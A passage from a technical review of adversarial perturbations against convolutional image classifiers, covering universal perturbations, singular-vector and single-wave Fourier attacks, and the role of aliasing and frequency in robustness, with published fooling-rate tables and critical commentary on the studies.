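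*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) lists two further problems: some adversarial examples violate the assumption that the network is locally linear, and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The inner product explains why many small changes can add up to a large one, but not which patterns a particular network is sensitive to, because that depends on its trained weights.

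### From one filter to a whole layer

A layer has many filters, and noise that matches one may do nothing to another. To find the noise that disturbs the layer most as a whole, one needs a description of how all its outputs depend on all the pixels. For small noise, this is

$$f(x+\eta)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,\eta,$$

where f(x) is the list of the layer's outputs and J(x) is the Jacobian, a table with one row per output and one column per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that pixel value. In a first convolutional layer, a row contains the filter's weights at the place where the filter sits and zeros everywhere else. The rectifier sets the row to zero if the output is switched off. In deeper layers, the rows combine the weights of all the layers before.

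Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the noise v that solves

$$\max_v\|Jv\|_q\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v\|_p=1.$$

When p and q are both 2, this is the ordinary top singular vector, the direction in which J stretches its input most, and the stretching factor is the largest singular value. Khrulkov and Oseledets set p to infinity, which limits the largest pixel change, and q to 10, which makes the strongest responses dominate the total. To get a pattern that works on many images, they maximise the sum of ‖J(x)v‖ to the power q over a batch of images.

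They solve this with a version of the power method, a classic procedure for finding singular vectors. With their settings, each step is

$$v\leftarrow\operatorname{sign}\big(J^\top\psi(Jv)\big),\qquad \psi(z)=\operatorname{sign}(z)\,|z|^{9}.$$

Multiplying by J gives the layer's response to the current pattern. The function ψ exaggerates the strongest responses, and multiplying by the transposed table Jᵀ converts them back into pixel values. The signs of those values form the new pattern. If J has a single row, this gives the signs of that row's entries in one step, as for a single filter. If J has many rows, the method settles on a compromise between them. Storing J for 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes, so the method computes only the products it needs.

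Khrulkov and Oseledets used the same 64 images throughout, scaled each pattern to an l-infinity norm of 10, and measured fooling rates on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Layer used to build the pattern | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 52% | 60% |
| First convolution after it | 39% | 33% |
| Second convolution after it | 50% | 50% |
| Third convolution after it | 50% | 52% |

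For ResNet50, the first convolutional layer gave 44% and three later layers gave 34% to 35%. Khrulkov and Oseledets conclude that layers near the input tend to give better patterns. The trend is not smooth, since there is a drop just after the pooling layer in both VGG networks.

A larger response in the layer does not always change more labels. In VGG-19, the third convolution in the table has a singular value of 3,064 and the pooling layer only 785, yet the pattern from the pooling layer fools more images. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that singular values could still be used to compare the robustness of networks, on the grounds that VGG-19's are generally larger than VGG-16's. But for the four layers in the table, VGG-16 has the larger values, even though it is harder to fool.

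The method reached a fooling rate of 56% on VGG-19 with only 16 images, and with q at 5 the rate levelled off at about 63%. This suggests that the layer's response to the noise depends little on the photograph, as it would if the noise acted mainly through the fixed weights. The VGG-19 pattern also fooled the other networks more often than their own patterns did, with rates of 60% on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet50. Khrulkov and Oseledets propose that edge-like noise disturbs all these networks because they all learn to detect edges. Many of their patterns consist of stripes and waves, which the next section explains. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adapts the method to patterns that change only a limited number of pixels.

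### Maximising activations without images

If the noise acts mainly through the weights, an attacker might not need images at all. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, feed the network the noise pattern δ by itself and adjust it to increase the average activation of every convolutional layer. They minimise

$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar l_i(\delta),$$

where l̄ᵢ is the mean output of layer i after the rectifier and K is the number of layers. Taking the mean after the rectifier matters: before it, the positive and negative responses to a striped pattern would cancel. The product forces the activations up in all layers together, since a single layer with a mean near zero would bring the whole product down. Mopuri and Garg found that it gave stronger patterns than a sum.

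Mopuri and Garg start from random noise, follow the gradient and clip the pattern to ±10 after each step. Most pixels soon get stuck at the limit, so every 300 steps they shrink the pattern to ±5 and continue. The resulting fooling rates were 81.6% on VGG-F and 80.9% on CaffeNet, two networks similar to AlexNet, and 56.4% on GoogLeNet, 47.1% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on VGG-19. Their description of the method as "data independent" is slightly too strong, because they use 1,000 held-out images to choose which version of the pattern to keep, although no image enters the optimisation.

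Fooling a network evidently takes more than strong activations. The optimised pattern for VGG-19 has a lower fooling rate than a typical random Gabor pattern, for which Co and colleagues measured 55.5% on the same network, though at a limit of 12 instead of 10. A pattern can raise the average activation through channels that have little influence on the label.

A test with a second dataset better supports the idea that such patterns act on generic filters. Mopuri and Garg applied patterns made for ImageNet networks to networks of the same design that had been trained to recognise places instead of objects. For VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the fooling rates changed by 4 and 6 percentage points. The fooling rates of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbations, which depend on training images, changed by 19 and 25 points.

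### Working from the label instead

The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which the first section described, ignores the hidden layers and looks only at the label. In symbols, its update for an image xᵢ that keeps its label under the current pattern v is

$$\Delta v_i=\arg\min_r\|r\|_2\ \text{ such that }\ \hat k(x_i+v+r)\ne\hat k(x_i),\qquad v\leftarrow\mathcal P(v+\Delta v_i).$$

Here k̂ is the predicted label, r is a candidate addition, and 𝒫 is the projection back within the size limit. With 10,000 images and an l-infinity limit of 10, the fooling rates on new images were 93.7% for VGG-F, 93.3% for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, 78.9% for GoogLeNet, 78.3% for VGG-16 and 77.8% for VGG-19.

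There is no single worst pattern. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images, they got patterns that looked alike but had almost no overlap pixel by pixel (normalised inner products of at most 0.1, where 1 means identical). Shifting a striped pattern by a quarter of a wavelength, for example, gives an inner product of zero with the original, but the filters respond just as strongly at shifted positions.

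The difference between matched and random noise in a single filter also appears in a whole network. On CaffeNet, a universal pattern with an l-2 length of 2,000 fooled the network on 85% of images, while random noise of the same length fooled it on 10%. In theory, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to fool the network, where d is the number of values in the image. For these images, that length is roughly 20,000, ten times that of the universal pattern. By the same formula, the smallest perturbation for an individual image has a length of only about 50, so a universal pattern is far less efficient than one made for a single image.

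One pattern can fool the network CaffeNet on many images because its sensitive directions are similar from image to image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images, which points straight at the nearest class boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, all these directions would lie on one line. CaffeNet is far from being a single linear classifier, but its directions still lay mostly within a small set of dimensions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions fooled the network on 38% of new images, nearly four times as many as ordinary random noise did.

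### Universal perturbations as features

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues asked whether the image or the perturbation contributes more to the network's output. They ran the image, the perturbation and their sum through VGG-19 separately, and each time recorded all 1,000 class scores before the softmax. They then computed how closely the scores for the sum correlate with the scores for each part.

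As a check, they added pairs of ordinary photographs together. In one pair, the network's scores for the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with its scores for one photograph and 0.19 with its scores for the other, and it gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". The sum kept the label of one of its two photographs in 445 of 1,000 pairs, and in 96% of those 445, the label came from the photograph with the higher correlation.

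When random noise was added to an image, the scores for the sum followed those for the image. The correlation was 0.91 even when the noise had a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range. With a universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion", the scores for the sum instead followed those for the perturbation, and their correlation with the scores for the image was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains the dominant features and that the image acts as noise. Universal perturbations without a chosen label also dominated the image, but less clearly.

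This result is partly due to the optimisation, which aimed for the same label on every image and so already required scores that depend little on the image. The more informative finding is that the perturbation produces similar scores on its own. When a perturbation was made for a single image, its scores correlated only weakly with those for the image and perturbation together, which still depended mostly on the image even though its label had changed. Such perturbations therefore seem to work only in combination with their image.

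If images act only as background, the choice of images used to build the perturbation should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues tried three other collections of photographs in place of ImageNet. On GoogLeNet, the share of images that received the chosen label was 59.9% with ImageNet and between 58.9% and 60.0% with the others. Plain white images and random noise made worse backgrounds, so some natural variety seems necessary.

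These features belong largely to one network. The "sea lion" perturbations also changed labels on other networks, but rarely to "sea lion". Excluding the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, they caused errors on 35% to 60% of images on networks they were not made for and produced the intended label on at most 1.6%. A perturbation that contained what sea lions have in common should have produced that label more often, so the part that transfers looks more like a general disturbance.

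The table compares universal perturbations that have no chosen target label, all at an l-infinity limit of 10. Zhang and colleagues report an evasion rate, while the others report a fooling rate.

| Source | What the method optimises | Images used | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mopuri and Garg | Mean activation in all convolutional layers | None, except to select the pattern | 47.1% | 43.6% |
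| Khrulkov and Oseledets | Change in one hidden layer | 64 | 52% | 60% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Change of label | 10,000 | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Class scores | ImageNet training images | 94.3% | 95.0% |

Methods that target the final output change the most labels, though they also use many more images. Exciting the hidden layers changes about half of the labels, but changing nearly all of them requires directing the excitation to where it affects the class scores.

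### Using a small filter to make the noise

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, turn the filter into the attacker's tool. They filter the image x with a small kernel k and add the result to the image:

$$x'=x+x*k .$$

The noise therefore differs from image to image, but the kernel k that produces it stays the same and has only 27 weights, 3 by 3 for each of three colours. Gradient descent on up to 3,000 images adjusts these weights to raise the network's loss, while a penalty keeps them small. This step needs access to the network, but attacking a new image afterwards takes only a single pass of the filter.

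Their summary gives success rates of 30% to 80% for 3 by 3 kernels on different networks, while their introduction gives 45% to 94%. Neither range is comparable with the figures in the table above, because the changes are much larger. Most of the experiments allow a root-mean-square change of about 25 brightness levels, whereas an l-infinity limit of 10 allows no more than 10.

The fairest comparison is with other noise of the same strength. Warnecke and Rieck first tried a standard edge-detection filter with no training. It did about as well as random noise on ResNet-50, slightly better on Inception v3 and worse on VGG-13, so disturbing the edges in a picture has no special effect alone. Kernels trained on 1,000 images doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 and tripled it on Inception v3. They also transferred well between networks. At this strength, a kernel trained on one network achieved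 69% to 102% of the success of the target network's own kernel.

One of the trained kernels for ResNet-50, scaled so that its largest weight has size 1 and rounded to one decimal place, is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0.8&-0.5\\0.8&-1&0.8\\-0.5&0.8&-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The kernel's weights add up to only 0.10 before rounding, so it adds little to flat areas. Their signs alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Because a filter responds most strongly to patterns that match its weights, this kernel responds most to image detail that alternates from pixel to pixel in the same way. A 5 by 5 kernel was used to make weaker changes, of about 8 brightness levels. Among the altered images that fooled ResNet-50, the network labeled 39.1% "window screen". The most effective Gabor pattern also produced that label on Inception v3.

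Filtering is linear, so applying a first-layer filter w to the altered image gives the same result as applying a modified filter, w + w∗k, to the original. Apart from clipping at the ends of the brightness range, the attack is equivalent to changing every first-layer filter by the same rule instead of changing the image.

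## Waves, frequency and downsampling in convolutional networks

Many of the patterns that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed from network weights are stripes and waves, although their method does not constrain the patterns' shape. This is partly because a convolution treats every position in the image alike, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such an operation.

### Images as sums of waves

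The spatial frequency of a striped pattern is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels have a frequency of 28. The highest frequency is 112, where light and dark alternate from one pixel to the next. Sloping stripes need two numbers, u for the cycles from left to right and v for the cycles from top to bottom. If m and n are the column and row of a pixel and N is the width of a square image, the wave is

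$$\exp\Big[2\pi i\,\frac{um+vn}{N}\Big].$$

This is a Fourier basis function, written as a complex number for convenience. Its real part is an ordinary cosine wave, and its imaginary part is the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Any N by N grid of numbers is a weighted sum of N² such waves, and the Fourier transform computes the weights. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) points out that photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, while random noise is equally strong at all frequencies.

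### Why the most sensitive direction is a wave

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, start from the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues and ask what it implies for a network made of convolutions. The argument is easiest to follow for a single row of pixels whose ends join up, so that the first pixel is the right-hand neighbour of the last. On six such pixels, the filter (−1, 0, 1) is the matrix

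$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0&0&-1\\-1&0&1&0&0&0\\0&-1&0&1&0&0\\0&0&-1&0&1&0\\0&0&0&-1&0&1\\1&0&0&0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a circulant matrix, each row after the first is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

Now let the input be a wave, with value e^{2πiun/N} at pixel n. Moving a wave along by p pixels is the same as multiplying it by the constant e^{2πiup/N}. The filter adds up moved copies of its input, so its output is

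$$\sum_p w(p)\,e^{2\pi i u(n+p)/N}=\Big[\sum_p w(p)\,e^{2\pi i up/N}\Big]\,e^{2\pi i un/N}.$$

The bracket does not depend on n, so the output is the same wave at the same frequency, only stronger or weaker and perhaps shifted sideways. In matrix terms, the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The absolute value of the bracket is the filter's gain at that frequency.

The filter (−1, 0, 1) has a gain of 2|sin(2πu/N)|, which is zero for a flat row and for the finest possible stripes. The gain peaks at N/4 cycles, where the stripes repeat every four pixels. In the previous section, these stripes drove the vertical-edge filter's output to its limit at every position.

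The same reasoning works in two dimensions and with several channels. At each frequency, a layer has one gain for every pair of input and output channels, and these gains form a small matrix. Convolution does not change a wave's frequency, so a stack of layers multiplies these matrices together separately for each frequency. The input direction that the stack amplifies most is a single wave with a particular mixture of colours, at the frequency whose product has the largest singular value.

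Tsuzuku and Sato prove this for stacks of linear convolutions with a stride of 1. They extend it to batch normalisation, which at test time only rescales and shifts each channel, and to skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The result holds for any weights, including random ones. The worst pattern for such a stack is therefore a wave with or without training, though training determines which wave it is.

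### Where the argument stops

Real networks depart from these assumptions. Most pad the border of the image with zeros instead of joining opposite edges, which matters little in the middle of a large image. The rectifier matters more because it cuts off the negative half of a wave, leaving a mixture of the original wave, a constant, and waves at two, four and higher even multiples of the original frequency. Max-pooling also mixes frequencies, and the proof does not cover it.

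A weaker form of the result holds for convolutions with stride. With a stride of s, the most sensitive pattern can be a combination of up to s² waves, or four for a stride of 2. These four waves can combine because they become indistinguishable once the layer skips every second value. The same rule applies to average pooling, which is a kind of strided convolution.

The theorem also measures noise by its l-2 length, whereas most attacks limit the largest change to any pixel. Under that limit, replacing each value of a smooth wave with its sign gives hard-edged stripes whose l-2 length is about 41% greater. The pattern that disturbs the hidden layers most also does not necessarily change the most labels, as the VGG-19 results in the previous section showed.

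### Adding one wave to every image

Experiments must test whether the conclusion holds in real networks. In the single Fourier attack, Tsuzuku and Sato add the same wave to all three colour channels of every image. The attacker only needs to choose two whole numbers, the wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies, and can find them by trying candidates on a batch of images and counting how many predicted labels change.

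For ImageNet, they chose a single frequency and used it against all four networks. The table gives fooling rates.

| Perturbation | Limit | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| One wave | 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Signs of the wave | 10/255 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Best precomputed universal perturbation | 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
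| Random noise | 20/255 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| One wave | 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

The wave changes about four times as many labels as random noise with the same size limit. Random noise with twice the limit still changes less than half as many labels as the wave, so the gap comes from the wave's structure rather than the size of the perturbation.

Tsuzuku and Sato's comparison with universal perturbations favors the wave, because they trained their own networks but tested them with patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already computed for other networks. Those patterns changed 78% to 94% of labels on the networks they were made for. One wave is therefore nearly as effective as a universal perturbation transferred from another network, but much less effective than one fitted to its target.

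Yin and colleagues independently found the same weakness. Their waves had an l-2 length of 15.7, or an amplitude of about 25 brightness levels if each colour gets a wave of that length. The most harmful waves lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to below 30%. At a length of 24, accuracy fell below 10%, although a person could still recognise the objects.

Networks for small images are even more sensitive. On CIFAR-10, waves with a limit of 10/255 changed 50.7% to 82.3% of labels on four convolutional networks, compared with 5.0% to 8.1% for random noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the rates were 72.3% to 95.8% for waves and 13.0% to 26.4% for random noise. Tsuzuku and Sato counted hundreds of frequencies that worked. Different waves are at right angles to one another, so the networks are vulnerable in hundreds of separate directions.

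On handwritten digits, three of the four networks hardly reacted to any wave. The fourth changed 90.2% of its labels, but it also changed 55.8% under random noise.

To check that waves are unusually effective, Tsuzuku and Sato also changed one fixed pixel by the full brightness range. The fooling rate was almost 0% in all settings. On CIFAR-10 this is a reasonable comparison because the two changes are similar in size. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the wave has an l-2 norm of about 1.5, and the change from a black pixel to a white one has a norm of 1.7.

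They attribute the lower rates of LeNet and DenseNet to max-pooling. This explanation is doubtful because VGG also uses max-pooling and was the most sensitive network on CIFAR-100.

### Is convolution the cause?

If convolution makes networks sensitive to waves, a network without it should be less sensitive. Tsuzuku and Sato tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On most datasets, it was not especially vulnerable to any particular frequency and resisted waves better than the convolutional networks did.

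This supports their theory but does not isolate convolution as the cause. The fully connected network was also much shallower than most of the others, and networks of this kind classify photographs far less accurately. It may have resisted the waves because it never learned the fine patterns that the better networks use. Even if convolution is responsible, the cause could be either that each filter covers only a small area or that it has the same weights everywhere.

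Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, ran a more careful comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained four kinds of small network: ordinary convolutional, convolutional with filters as wide as the image, locally connected (small filters, but different weights at each position) and fully connected. The linear versions of all four reached similar accuracies of 35% to 41%, which removes the objection about accuracy.

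Only the ordinary convolutional networks had perturbations with much energy at high frequencies. Either removing weight sharing or widening the filters greatly reduced that energy, so the bias toward high frequencies seems to need both shared weights and narrow filters.

Their explanation is the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which implies that a filter covering only a few pixels cannot be selective about frequency. For example, the filter (−1, 0, 1) still has 71% of its maximum gain at half its preferred frequency and at one and a half times that frequency. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained 3 by 3 filters to respond to one particular wave, the filters also responded to waves of similar frequency.

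In a further experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint signal to the training and test images that revealed each image's category. When the signal was at high frequencies, linear convolutional networks with three hidden layers used it and reached an accuracy of 98.5%. Locally connected networks of the same depth reached 54.7%. The fully connected and full-width networks stayed at about 41%, no better than without the signal.

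Projected gradient descent still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every type of network, including vision transformers. Convolution influences which patterns cause errors and helps to explain why a ready-made wave can cause them, but networks without convolution are just as vulnerable to perturbations made for a single image.

### High frequencies or low ones

People barely notice very fine patterns, so many researchers assumed that adversarial perturbations must be high-frequency. Blurring and JPEG compression therefore seemed like natural defences, because they discard fine detail.

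In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) showed that networks use high-frequency detail. They split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original, and a high-frequency part, which a person can hardly see. For some images, a ResNet-18 labelled the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly.

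These examples were selected. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one of the parts and tested them on complete images, the low-frequency part gave 75.2% accuracy and the high-frequency part gave 10.0%, which is chance for ten categories. Yin and colleagues got above 50% on ImageNet from high frequencies alone, but they also removed the low frequencies from the test images. Fine detail evidently contains plenty of information about the label, but a network trained only on fine detail fails when the test images also contain low frequencies.

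Tsuzuku and Sato mapped the fooling rate of every wave on ImageNet and found that the networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to very fine waves. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also had most of their strength at low and middle frequencies. The sensitivity to middle frequencies fits the suggestion in the section on procedural noise that stripes do most damage at some intermediate width. It also resembles the profile that Chowers and Weiss measured in first layers, though the map reflects all the layers.

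The map published by Yin and colleagues is compatible with the previous map, but it covers a smaller range of frequencies. They describe an ordinary ImageNet network as highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, which seems to contradict the previous map, but theirs extends to only 31 cycles in each direction, out of a possible 112. Vertical stripes at 31 cycles repeat about every 7 pixels, so they are still fairly coarse.

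Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that which frequencies in a perturbation affect a network's output most depends on the dataset. They measured these effects using the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. For ordinary networks, high frequencies had the most effect on CIFAR-10, while low to middle frequencies had the most effect on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a version with smaller images and fewer categories.

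They also trained networks with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies deleted at random. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. So networks trained on ImageNet depend far more on coarse structure than those trained on CIFAR-10, which can rely on fine detail.

One plausible reason is that a CIFAR-10 image fits a whole object into 32 by 32 pixels, so differences between neighbouring pixels can outline its shape. In a large photograph, neighbouring pixels are usually almost the same. But image size cannot be the whole explanation, because Maiya and colleagues report similar behaviour at other sizes.

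*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 are sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while those trained on TinyImageNet are mainly sensitive to low ones. It attributes the difference to the network's own frequency bias as well as to the dataset.

The frequencies a network is sensitive to depend partly on how it is trained. Yin and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues found that mix-up, which trains a network on blends of two images, makes it use more high-frequency information. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) likewise conclude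 that the sensitive frequencies depend on dataset, training method and architecture, and they show that adding a penalty to the loss can shift those frequencies.

To measure how attacks depend on frequency, some researchers compute the spectrum of perturbations found by an unrestricted attack, while others restrict the attack to one frequency band and count its successes. The results can differ because an unrestricted attack may produce mostly high-frequency perturbations even when low-frequency ones would also succeed. Yin and colleagues make this point against JPEG compression as a defense, arguing that an attacker who can't use high frequencies will search the others. The limit on perturbation size also affects the spectrum. Maiya and colleagues note that attacks with an l-infinity limit take signs, which turns smooth waves into hard-edged ones and so adds high frequencies that the gradient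 did not contain.

The way a study divides frequencies into bands can also decide which band does best. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, computed universal perturbations for low, middle and high frequencies, with limits based on what a person can see instead of a fixed number of brightness levels. The middle band did best by a wide margin. On ResNet-50, its perturbation had a fooling rate of 84.9%, slightly above the 84.2% of an ordinary universal perturbation. But the middle band would probably have done best anyway, because it contains 44 of the 64 frequencies in each 8×8 pixel block, while the low and high bands contain only 10 each.

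*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still describes the findings in this field as contradictory. Much of the contradiction goes away when we specify the dataset and the test. For ordinary networks on ImageNet, the evidence favours low and middle frequencies, whereas high frequencies matter much more on CIFAR-10.

### How a fine wave becomes a coarse one

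High frequencies have one more route into a network. Take a wave with 100 cycles across 224 pixels and keep every second pixel. The value at the m-th remaining pixel is

$$\cos\Big(2\pi\cdot\frac{100\cdot 2m}{224}\Big)=\cos\Big(2\pi\cdot\frac{100\,m}{112}\Big)=\cos\Big(2\pi\cdot\frac{12\,m}{112}\Big).$$

The last step works because 100 is 112 minus 12, and adding or subtracting whole turns doesn't change a cosine. The remaining 112 pixels show a wave with 12 cycles, and the original count of 100 can't be determined from them. This effect is called aliasing, and it also makes a finely striped shirt shimmer with broad bands on television.

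A row of 112 pixels can show at most 56 cycles, so any higher frequency must turn into a lower one. In two dimensions, keeping every second row and column merges the waves in groups of four. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, give a formula for this merging. When every second row and column remains, it amounts to

$$X'(u,v)=\tfrac14\Big[X(u,v)+X\big(u+\tfrac N2,v\big)+X\big(u,v+\tfrac N2\big)+X\big(u+\tfrac N2,v+\tfrac N2\big)\Big].$$

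Here N is the width of the image before downsampling, and X(u, v) and X′(u, v) are the Fourier coefficients of the wave with frequencies u and v before and after downsampling. In the example, 12 + 112 = 124, and a cosine with 124 cycles across 224 pixels is identical to one with 100. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the image before downsampling, which removes the waves that are too fine for the smaller image to represent.

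*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) shows how an attacker could exploit downsampling. Its example is a simple edge filter with a stride of 2, which skips every other position. The attacker alters the pixels that the filter's output still depends on, and uses the remaining pixels to make the change less visible. With a limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel, the altered picture looks the same to a person, but the filter's output is completely different.

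Convolutional layers could learn to blur their input before downsampling it. Ribeiro and Schön tested whether this happens in a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. The network shrinks its feature maps at seven points, and they compared the strengths of the waves just before and after each one, ignoring waves weaker than a tenth of the strongest. About half of the frequency components after downsampling contained aliased waves, and in most of these, several waves had merged into one.

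The amount of this aliasing was almost the same for images the network classified correctly and images it misclassified. When Ribeiro and Schön attacked the network with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, aliasing rose only slightly as accuracy collapsed. They conclude that aliasing is not the main weakness behind these attacks.

A second experiment suggests how networks tolerate aliasing. A small ResNet learned to classify noisy waves into 400 frequencies with 99.2% accuracy, although more than half of its frequency components were aliased. When the noise was strong, adding channels helped but adding layers did not. Different channels may alias the same wave in different ways, which would allow later layers to identify its original frequency.

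Counting aliased components could miss an attack that does its damage through a few of them without changing the total much. Removing the aliasing and attacking again would show whether this happens.

### Networks with less aliasing

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba blurred the feature maps in VGG-11 and ResNet-50 before each downsampling step and around each max-pooling step. Rectifiers can also cause aliasing, because they create new frequencies that may be too high for the grid. To reduce this, the researchers enlarged the feature map before the rectifier, then blurred the rectifier's output and shrank it again. They also shifted each channel upwards until at least 60% of its values were positive, so that the rectifier would cut off less.

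The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, with l-infinity limits on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Network | No attack | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Blurred input only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
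| Adversarially trained, first two blocks anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% |

The anti-aliased network does far better than the ordinary one at the smallest limit, even though it was trained without adversarial images. Most of the benefit is gone at a limit of 8. On TinyImageNet, accuracy on clean images fell more, from 66.6% to 48.5%, while accuracy at a limit of 2 rose from 4.0% to 21.8%.

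It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reduced aliasing. On ResNet-50, blurring alone did significantly worse than blurring combined with the upward shift. The shift changes how much of every channel gets through the rectifier, so it could affect robustness for reasons other than aliasing.

Anti-aliasing helped adversarially trained networks against attacks with an l-2 limit. At the largest limit tested, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 22.3% to 38.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.3% to 47.1% on TinyImageNet. Some of these results look too good, such as those for a one-step l-2 attack on TinyImageNet, where accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 54.4% as the limit rose from 0 to 8. So small a drop can mean that the attack is missing perturbations that would fool the network, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did not test larger limits or gradient-free attacks.

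### Cutting out the high frequencies exactly

Blurring leaves some aliasing. Spectral pooling avoids it by shrinking the feature map in the frequency domain. For a 56 by 56 map, it computes the Fourier transform, keeps the 28 by 28 block of lowest frequencies and transforms that block back. This removes the high frequencies that would otherwise turn into low ones.

The sharp cut-off also causes faint ripples around the edges of objects. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) reduce these ripples by gradually weakening the frequencies towards the edge of the block. They call the method "aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling" (ASAP). They trained five networks with it on ImageNet, then attacked the networks with a limit of 1/255, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store.

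| Network | Downsampling | No attack | One-step attack | Multi-step attack (APGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 69.56% | 21.20% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-18 | ASAP | 69.53% | 36.44% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.85% | 36.00% | 0.07% |
| ResNet-50 | ASAP | 77.12% | 57.72% | 0.67% |
| ResNet-101 | Standard | 77.25% | 38.66% | 0.04% |
| ResNet-101 | ASAP | 78.11% | 59.56% | 1.32% |

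ASAP looks like a substantial defence against the one-step attack, but the gain nearly vanishes against APGD, a stronger relative of projected gradient descent. Under APGD, a network with ASAP still gets 99% of images wrong, so it is not robust in any useful sense, although Grabinski and colleagues are right that its accuracy is significantly higher as a ratio. Part of the one-step gain may also come from training, because they trained the ASAP networks themselves but used standard networks that were already trained.

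On CIFAR-10, ASAP raised ResNet-18's accuracy under APGD from 72.5% to 75.1%, but slightly lowered accuracy for one of the other three networks. The attack must have been weak, since the ordinary ResNet-50 in the previous table reached only 11.7% at a limit of 2. ASAP was more useful with one-step adversarial training, which sometimes produces networks that resist only the one-step attack. Replacing standard downsampling with ASAP in this training raised ResNet-18's average accuracy under projected gradient descent from 21.1% to 32.7%, and reduced the variation between training runs from about 15 points to less than one.

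Aliasing in the downsampling steps therefore contributes to the weakness of ordinary networks, but removing it leaves nearly all of that weakness.

Later research has mostly applied spectral pooling and blurring to problems other than adversarial attacks. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) uses ASAP to remove artefacts from the images that explain a network's diagnosis. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that large blurring filters in the first layer suppress random noise. The noise energy that gets through a filter k pixels wide is at most proportional to 1/k², so doubling the width cuts this limit to a quarter.

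The proof does not carry over to adversarial noise. Random noise spreads its energy over all frequencies, so the amount that passes through a filter depends on the filter's average gain, which blurring lowers by removing most frequencies. An attacker can put all the energy into the frequencies where the gain is highest. A filter that averages k by k pixels has a gain of 1 for a uniform change in brightness, however large k is, and a gain close to 1 for any wave whose wavelength is much longer than the filter's width.

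## Which filters carry the damage

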